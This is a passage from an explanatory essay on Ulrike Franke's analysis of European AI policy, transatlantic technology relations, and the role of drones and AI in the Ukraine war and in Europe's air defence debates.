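Her advice on these issues takes up one short paragraph. She wanted Europe to invest more in AI safety, and she repeated a British think tank's recommendations to track AI progress and bring more technical experts into government. This advice doesn't cover how a government should respond to a rumour that a rival is close to AGI, although better tracking might help it judge whether the rumour is true.

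The subject has become more pressing since 2021, when Franke could still call AI systems "narrow", because each did one task, and "brittle", because they failed when the task changed slightly. The leading models of 2026 don't fit that description, since the same model can write software, prove new theorems and work on a task by itself for hours. GPT-3, which she had worried could be used for disinformation, was an early step towards them.

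### What she recommended

Franke had to rely heavily on American research for the study, and she thought this was a problem in itself. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, mentioned China 699 times in its final report and Russia 64 times. Russia mattered at least as much as China for European security. Americans also had little reason to study what military AI would mean for small states.

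She therefore proposed a European Security Commission on AI, with members from different EU countries, companies and civil society, to study how AI affects European security and recommend what to do. She also proposed a new European research centre to work on similar questions and train policymakers. She wanted the EU to keep its focus on ethical AI and to offer trustworthy technology to emerging countries that might otherwise buy Chinese systems. She repeated her earlier call for the EU to ask its members for military AI strategies.

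A commission of this kind could have filled the gap in research. It would have had more trouble changing policy, because it would have had to persuade 27 governments, whereas the American commission advised one government with one army. Franke partly blamed the EU's lack of interest in geopolitics on its members keeping control of defence.

She also wanted the EU to work closely with the United States. She wrote that Europe could not keep an equal distance from Washington and Beijing, though its interests would not always match America's. Dragoș Tudorache, who chaired the committee that had requested the study, also called the transatlantic digital partnership a key part of Europe's external policy, according to European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI*.

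### Two objections

In *The Real “Brussels Effect” and Responsible Global Use of AI*, the science-policy specialist Burns (2024) quotes Franke's study as a clear example of Europe's habit of aligning with America. He argues that this alignment limits where European firms can do business but does little to make AI more ethical, since American policy is not known for ethical restraint. He also thinks Europe could spread dangerous AI, because the EU's AI Act does not stop companies from exporting systems that they may not use within the EU.

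Burns quotes Franke a little unfairly. He cites her call to work with the United States "to face China", but in her next sentence she advises against tying AI cooperation to the confrontation with China. He also admits that nobody can make solid predictions about such exports. But his point about the AI Act is good. Franke wanted to protect emerging countries from Chinese surveillance technology and assumed that the European alternative would be trustworthy, which will be true only if the EU also controls what its companies sell abroad.

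The other objection is that Europe lacks the means for digital sovereignty. Calderaro and Blumfelde divide AI into data, algorithms and hardware, and argue that a country has to be sovereign in all three. They find that the EU has rules for data but no leading AI industry and no coherent defence strategy to drive one. According to figures they cite, private investment in AI companies between 2013 and 2021 was $52 billion in the United States, $17 billion in China and $6 billion in the EU. They conclude that the EU has few tools besides regulation.

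Franke knew most of these weaknesses. She noted that the EU's share of the world chip market had been stuck at around 10 per cent for thirty years, but she still thought Europe could compete for third place in AI. Later figures support the sceptics. In *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, Chhangani and Kumar (2025) count about forty large foundation models (general models on which other AI products are built) from the United States in 2025, fifteen from China and three from the EU. They add that three American companies provide the cloud computing behind roughly 70 per cent of Europe's digital services.

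A country can have influence without being self-sufficient. The later ECFR article points out that ASML controls 79 per cent of the world market for lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. It suggests that the EU trade access to these machines for computing power or advanced AI models. This would be politically difficult because the Netherlands would bear the cost of any export restriction and the other members would have to agree on when to use one.

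### What happened next

One idea Franke listed in January 2021 was carried out within months. In June the EU and the United States launched the Trade and Technology Council, which was meant to agree on common standards for new technologies. Its ministers met six times up to April 2024. It did not prevent the disputes that followed, and Calcara's Atlantic Council paper *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) again recommended regular talks so that the two sides would not surprise each other.

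The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, excludes purely military AI. Franke had not asked the EU to regulate it, but the exclusion leaves no European rules on military AI for the Brussels effect to spread. Burns notes that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States has signed, also leaves out defence.

The Biden and Trump administrations both worsened Washington's relations with Europe. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips to most EU members, including Poland and the Baltic states, some of America's most loyal allies. Trump repealed the rule in May, and the EU later promised to buy $40 billion of American chips as part of a trade deal. In July the Trump administration published a plan to make other countries rely on American AI, from chips to applications, which was the dependence that supporters of digital sovereignty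 wanted to avoid.

Franke had warned the EU that technology alliances including only some of its members could divide Europeans. In December 2025 the United States launched one, Pax Silica, to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Sweden and Greece have joined, but the EU has not. According to Calcara, the Netherlands hesitated because it did not want to sideline the EU.

She did not foresee that the United States would waver on China. In 2021 the Americans wanted to contain China and the Europeans were reluctant. In April 2025 Trump banned sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip, but allowed them again in July, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee. Europeans who had agreed to a common front would have found its purpose unclear.

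Calcara thinks a grand agreement on AI is out of reach for now. Like Franke in 2021, he recommends starting where the two sides already agree, but his example is older types of chips, where both want to stop cheap Chinese products from driving out other suppliers.

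## What does she conclude from drones and AI in the Ukraine war?

When Franke wrote about swarms and military AI in 2019, she had only forecasts and trials to go on. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she could study a war in which both sides used drones by the thousand and later by the million. She cautiously concludes that drones have changed the fighting a great deal and AI much less so far, and she warns Europeans not to assume their next war will look like this one.

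### Cheap drones in huge numbers

In ECFR's *Drones in Ukraine and beyond*, Franke called the war in Ukraine a "step change" because no one had ever used so many drones. RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month. Franke disagreed with the many commentators who, by August 2023, were calling it the first drone war, because armed forces had already used drones in Vietnam, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and in the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

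She found the number of civilian drones in the war most remarkable. Many of Ukraine's drones, and possibly most, were models for hobbyists and businesses, especially quadcopters from the Chinese firm DJI. They did not last long at the front, but they were cheap and easy to replace. Both armies flew them, although DJI had suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine a few weeks into the war.

A month later, Franke and Jenny Söderström explained in their ECFR study *Star Tech Enterprise* why such losses could make sense. A small commercial drone cost up to about €2,000, while a single artillery shell could cost more than twice as much and be harder to replace. A drone that helps gunners hit their target with fewer shells can therefore pay for itself even if it never comes back. Franke and Söderström thought such spotting often mattered more than the drones' own strikes.

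Drones then took over some of the artillery's work. Soldiers wearing video goggles steered fast first-person-view (FPV) drones, originally built for racing, straight into their targets. In *Transformation technologique et stratégique de la guerre* (2024), based on a talk she gave that February, Franke argued that soldiers often used them because other weapons were too expensive or had run out. Her later article for ECFR on lessons for the West, *Drones in Ukraine*, adds that a proper anti-tank weapon is usually better against a tank. In an interview listed by ECFR, she said that the large numbers of drones used and lost were a sign of gaps elsewhere.

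Ukraine aimed to make one million drones in 2024, raised the target to two million in March, and announced in October that it could make four million a year. Russia reportedly kept pace. These figures describe plans and capacity, not drones delivered. Franke's figures for the number of drone types are also rough: "hundreds" in 2023, more than 70 on the Ukrainian side in 2024, and about 100 in the later article. Even so, Germany was far behind. In 2024 the Bundeswehr used eight types and had more than a hundred drones of only one type.

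With hundreds of drones in the air at once, the front became almost transparent. Ordinary infantry could now watch the kind of pictures that only senior commanders used to get from satellites and aircraft. A battalion commander at Bakhmut compared the view of the Russian positions to "a nature movie". Neither side could gather a large force without the other seeing and attacking it, so both found it hard to advance. Even soldiers well behind the front knew that a drone might find them at any moment. This fits her doctoral finding that the deepest effect of drones was on how combatants experience war.

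Any one drone model can lose its value quickly. In 2022 the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone, helped to stop the Russian column heading for Kyiv and inspired a popular song. By 2024 it no longer mattered much, mainly because of air defences. Jamming reduces the value of small drones by cutting the radio link to the pilot, and in places it is so heavy that no drone can take off. In a lecture to an Oxford audience, reported in *War of the Drones* (Lofthouse, 2025), Franke said that a new device brings an advantage of days, or at most weeks, before the enemy captures and copies it. She also warned that for every video of a drone hitting a tank there might be a dozen to fifty failures.

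### Chinese parts, American satellites and volunteers

By 2016 the Chinese firm DJI was making two-thirds of the world's consumer drones. Chinese firms also make most of the components, from plastic parts to motors and video transmitters, so Ukraine has become a drone power that depends on China, a partner of Russia. China has restricted exports of some parts, and Ukrainians have complained of defective parts, which led to rumours of sabotage. Ukraine has begun to make its own components, but Franke expects this to take a long time and to need European help. She told the Oxford audience that if China took part directly in a war, "we'd have a real problem".

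Ukraine also depends on American companies. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry much of its military communication, and over 30,000 terminals arrived in the first 15 months of the war. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then limited their use in attacks, which sometimes forced the Ukrainian military to change its operations. "No individual should have this power", Franke said in a comment quoted by ECFR. This was a serious case of the shift in power from states to companies that she had described in 2021. But she and Söderström doubted that any state could have provided the same internet access. They advised Europeans to build up their own suppliers and to study American plans for contracts that guarantee service in wartime.

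Cheap drones also let civilians take part in the war. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group formed after Russia's first invasion in 2014, developed an eight-rotor drone that the army uses for surveillance and attack. People abroad raised money for so many TB2s that at one point the armed forces apparently had more than they needed. Franke thinks this involvement is mostly good, but she expects it to cause trouble for democracies, because committed citizens can deepen political divisions or push governments into positions that make diplomacy harder.

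### What AI does in the war

Most of the AI Franke found in Ukraine was not on drones. Software from the American firm Primer transcribes and translates Russian communications. Helsing, a European company, speeds up the analysis of satellite images. The Ukrainian defence ministry used Clearview's facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their families. Targeting software picks out possible targets and, once a person confirms them, passes them on automatically. According to the 2023 study, this cut the time between finding and destroying a target to just over 30 seconds.

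Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, the chief executive of Palantir, an American data firm, has claimed that it is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Franke and Söderström point out that companies use the war to show their products to future customers, and that they give few details.

AI in drones at first mainly automated take-off and landing. In 2023 Russian Telegram channels reported that the Lancet kamikaze drone was using AI to analyse its camera footage, which Franke and Söderström thought hard to verify. In the French article, Franke noted that reports were increasingly describing Lancets that found and attacked targets on their own, and wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were getting closer. But she called AI's effect on the battlefield gradual and left open whether it would cause a revolution in military affairs.

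By January 2025 she was describing autonomous drones as the theme of the year, mainly because of jamming. An ordinary FPV drone is useless once its pilot loses the video feed. If the drone has software that can recognise and follow a target, the pilot can choose one while the link still works and the drone can finish the attack alone.

Franke was more sceptical about swarms. In 2019 they had been her best candidate for a truly new way of fighting, but at Oxford she said that swarming had not yet worked in any military application, despite many boasts. This may be changing. In February 2026 Lorenz Meier, whose company Auterion makes drone software, told McElroy in *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* that swarms were appearing at the front, although they were still new. Meier sells the technology and gave no combat results. Franke's doubts are out of date only if these swarms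 work reliably under fire.

People still seem to make most decisions to kill. A February 2026 study by Ifri, a French research institute, found that AI in Ukraine mostly does narrow jobs, such as correcting a drone's route or guiding it over the last stretch, while human operators keep control of lethal decisions. Meier also says that a person chooses the target. But this control now ends earlier, and once the link to the drone is gone, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian comes near. Swarms make control even harder because, according to McElroy, each drone makes its own choices and coordinates with the others, and it is difficult to see how one operator could check them all.

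The war also gives a concrete reason for the arms race Franke feared in 2018. Each side jams the other's drones, so each has to give its own drones more autonomy. She does not expect a war in which machines fight only each other and people are unharmed.

### Have drones revolutionised war?

Franke concludes that drones have mostly not revolutionised warfare. According to Lofthouse's report of her lecture, she said that NATO had not changed its doctrine because of drones, and that in Ukraine they had helped to produce a stalemate much like that of the First World War, when machine guns kept both armies in their trenches. If there was a revolution, she saw it in manufacturing, because success now depends on how quickly a country can redesign and build its drones.

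In her article on lessons for the West, she suggested that Ukraine might be a "peak moment" for drone warfare. The war is fought mainly over land, air defences kept crewed aircraft away for long periods, and both sides could buy civilian drones freely. Small drones would be less useful at sea, over long distances or in bad weather, and hard to buy in a war against China.

The best-known academic case against a drone revolution is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors. They examined the common beliefs that drones favour the attacker, help weak armed forces catch up with strong ones, and eliminate close combat. In the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces to be effective. The TB2's record in Ukraine fits these findings well. Franke and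 Söderström describe how Ukraine fired American HIMARS rockets at Russian radars and command posts, which opened gaps in the air defences for TB2s to fly through.

The argument fits FPV drones less well. A drone's vulnerability matters little if it costs less than a shell and its owner expects to lose it. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Ukraine now uses drones against roughly 80 to 85 per cent of frontline targets. QOSHE's *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) attributes up to 70 per cent of casualties in some parts of the front to small drones.

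Some analysts use this kind of evidence to argue that the war is a clear break from earlier warfare. In CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz contrasts it with an earlier era, in which the United States fired a few very expensive missiles at a limited number of targets. Ukraine had no such missiles and Russia had relatively few, so both looked for weapons they could make in large numbers. The Hudson Institute goes further and sees a new form of conflict, "hyperwar", in which drones, sensors and AI work together.

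The figures show that drones dominate this front, which does not mean they would dominate another. CEPA itself attributes the shift to a shortage of shells, because early in the war Russia fired up to 60,000 a day and Ukraine could not match this. This supports Franke's view of drones as a substitute. The best evidence against her comes from outside Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects the idea that drones matter only to armies without better weapons, citing the trouble that Iran's drones recently caused very well-equipped American and Gulf forces.

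Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by a revolution. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts a tactical revolution but doubts the strategic effect, because defences against drones are improving fast. Calcara and his co-authors were right that drones do not simply favour the attacker. In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the defender, and Meier says they can stop an assault but cannot easily take territory. But a weapon that makes attacking so dangerous has changed how armies fight, even if not in the way its early admirers expected.

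The ground fighting in Ukraine probably qualifies as a revolution in military affairs. NATO had not changed its doctrine, but that is weak evidence against a revolution, because armed forces can be slow to react to a change that has already happened. Franke's caution is better founded for wars at sea or between strong air forces, because we can learn much less about those from Ukraine.

### What Europe should buy

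In 2023 Franke and Söderström advised European armed forces to buy many more drones that were cheap enough to lose. They contrasted Ukraine's losses with a planned European drone that could cost €200 million per aircraft. Franke later qualified this advice in the ECFR article. She wrote that if European countries had bought 100,000 quadcopters in 2023, most would be useless by now, although the idea had seemed sensible at the time. She now wants manufacturers that can expand production quickly, and drones with parts that are easy to swap.

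She also wants faster procurement. One company told her and Söderström that work it had done in six weeks in Ukraine would have taken months or years elsewhere. They thought a country at peace should be able to switch to wartime speed, though they did not think it should copy the procedures of a country fighting for its existence.

Drone companies cannot keep engineers and production lines ready without orders, and soldiers cannot train with equipment that nobody has bought, so Europe will have to pay for some drones that soon become obsolete. Joint production with Ukraine can reduce this waste. Auterion and a Ukrainian partner plan to make 30,000 drones in Germany for the front, which would keep a factory busy and quickly show whether the design works. According to DW's *Ukraine's expertise comes in handy for international drone alliances* (2026), Germany and other countries are expanding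 such partnerships.

### Drones over Europe

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Hours later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall", which came to mean a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the EU's eastern border. Franke complained that people had begun to treat it as "a silver bullet to all of our security questions" (Johnson, 2025, *Building Europe's Drone Wall*). Drones had also appeared over airports in cities such as Copenhagen and Berlin, but these generally did not take off in Russia or Belarus, so defences at the border would not stop them.

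An attack in August 2026 supported her view. According to FPRI's *Drone Defense and Deterrence Questions in Germany* (2026), a small drone carrying explosives hit a parked Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport without exploding, and a second drone collided with another cargo aircraft, which had to make an emergency landing. A small drone could hardly have flown to Leipzig from Russia or Belarus.

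Franke thought a border system was feasible. The Commission wanted it fully working by the end of 2027, while German defence minister Boris Pistorius said it would take longer than three or four years. Franke called the Commission's date ambitious but possible, because many of the radars and other sensors already existed. She expected national armed forces to run the system and stressed that their equipment had to work together.

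By July 2026 she was much less patient. She wrote in a *World Politics Review* column, summarised by DroneXL (2026), that the EU's drone defences were "largely missing in action". Romania had counted more than 40 incursions in six months. In May a Russian drone had crashed into a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați, injuring a mother and her son. Latvia's prime minister and defence minister had lost their posts over a botched response to drone sightings. In January Poland had gone ahead alone with a €3.5 billion contract for 18 anti-drone batteries, due to start operating by the end of 2026.

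Franke was right that national forces would do the building, but the coordination she had called for was missing. She wants the EU to lend money to the countries that are building defences, press the border states that are not to start, and stop governments from testing the same jammers separately. She also warns against adding tasks such as migration control to the project.

Even a well-coordinated system would let some drones through. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Europe's drone wall* (2025) calls the idea of a wall unhelpful, because even Ukraine, with all its experience, comes nowhere near stopping every drone when Russia launches several hundred a night. Zvenyhorodskyi (*In Russia's Long Drone Shadow*, 2026) warns that Russia could use drones against Europe on a much larger scale once the war in Ukraine pauses, and thinks Europeans will need Kyiv's help to prepare.

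Ukraine's way of attacking is a less obvious model. Franke thinks it could be a "dangerous miscalculation" to conclude that small, cheap drones have beaten larger and more sophisticated weapons. Ukraine sent FPV drones against tanks partly because it was short of shells and anti-tank weapons. A European army that bought drones instead of these would create the same shortage and might end up in the same kind of stalemate. Iran's success against American and Gulf forces shows that rich countries need better defences against cheap drones, not that they can do without artillery and aircraft.
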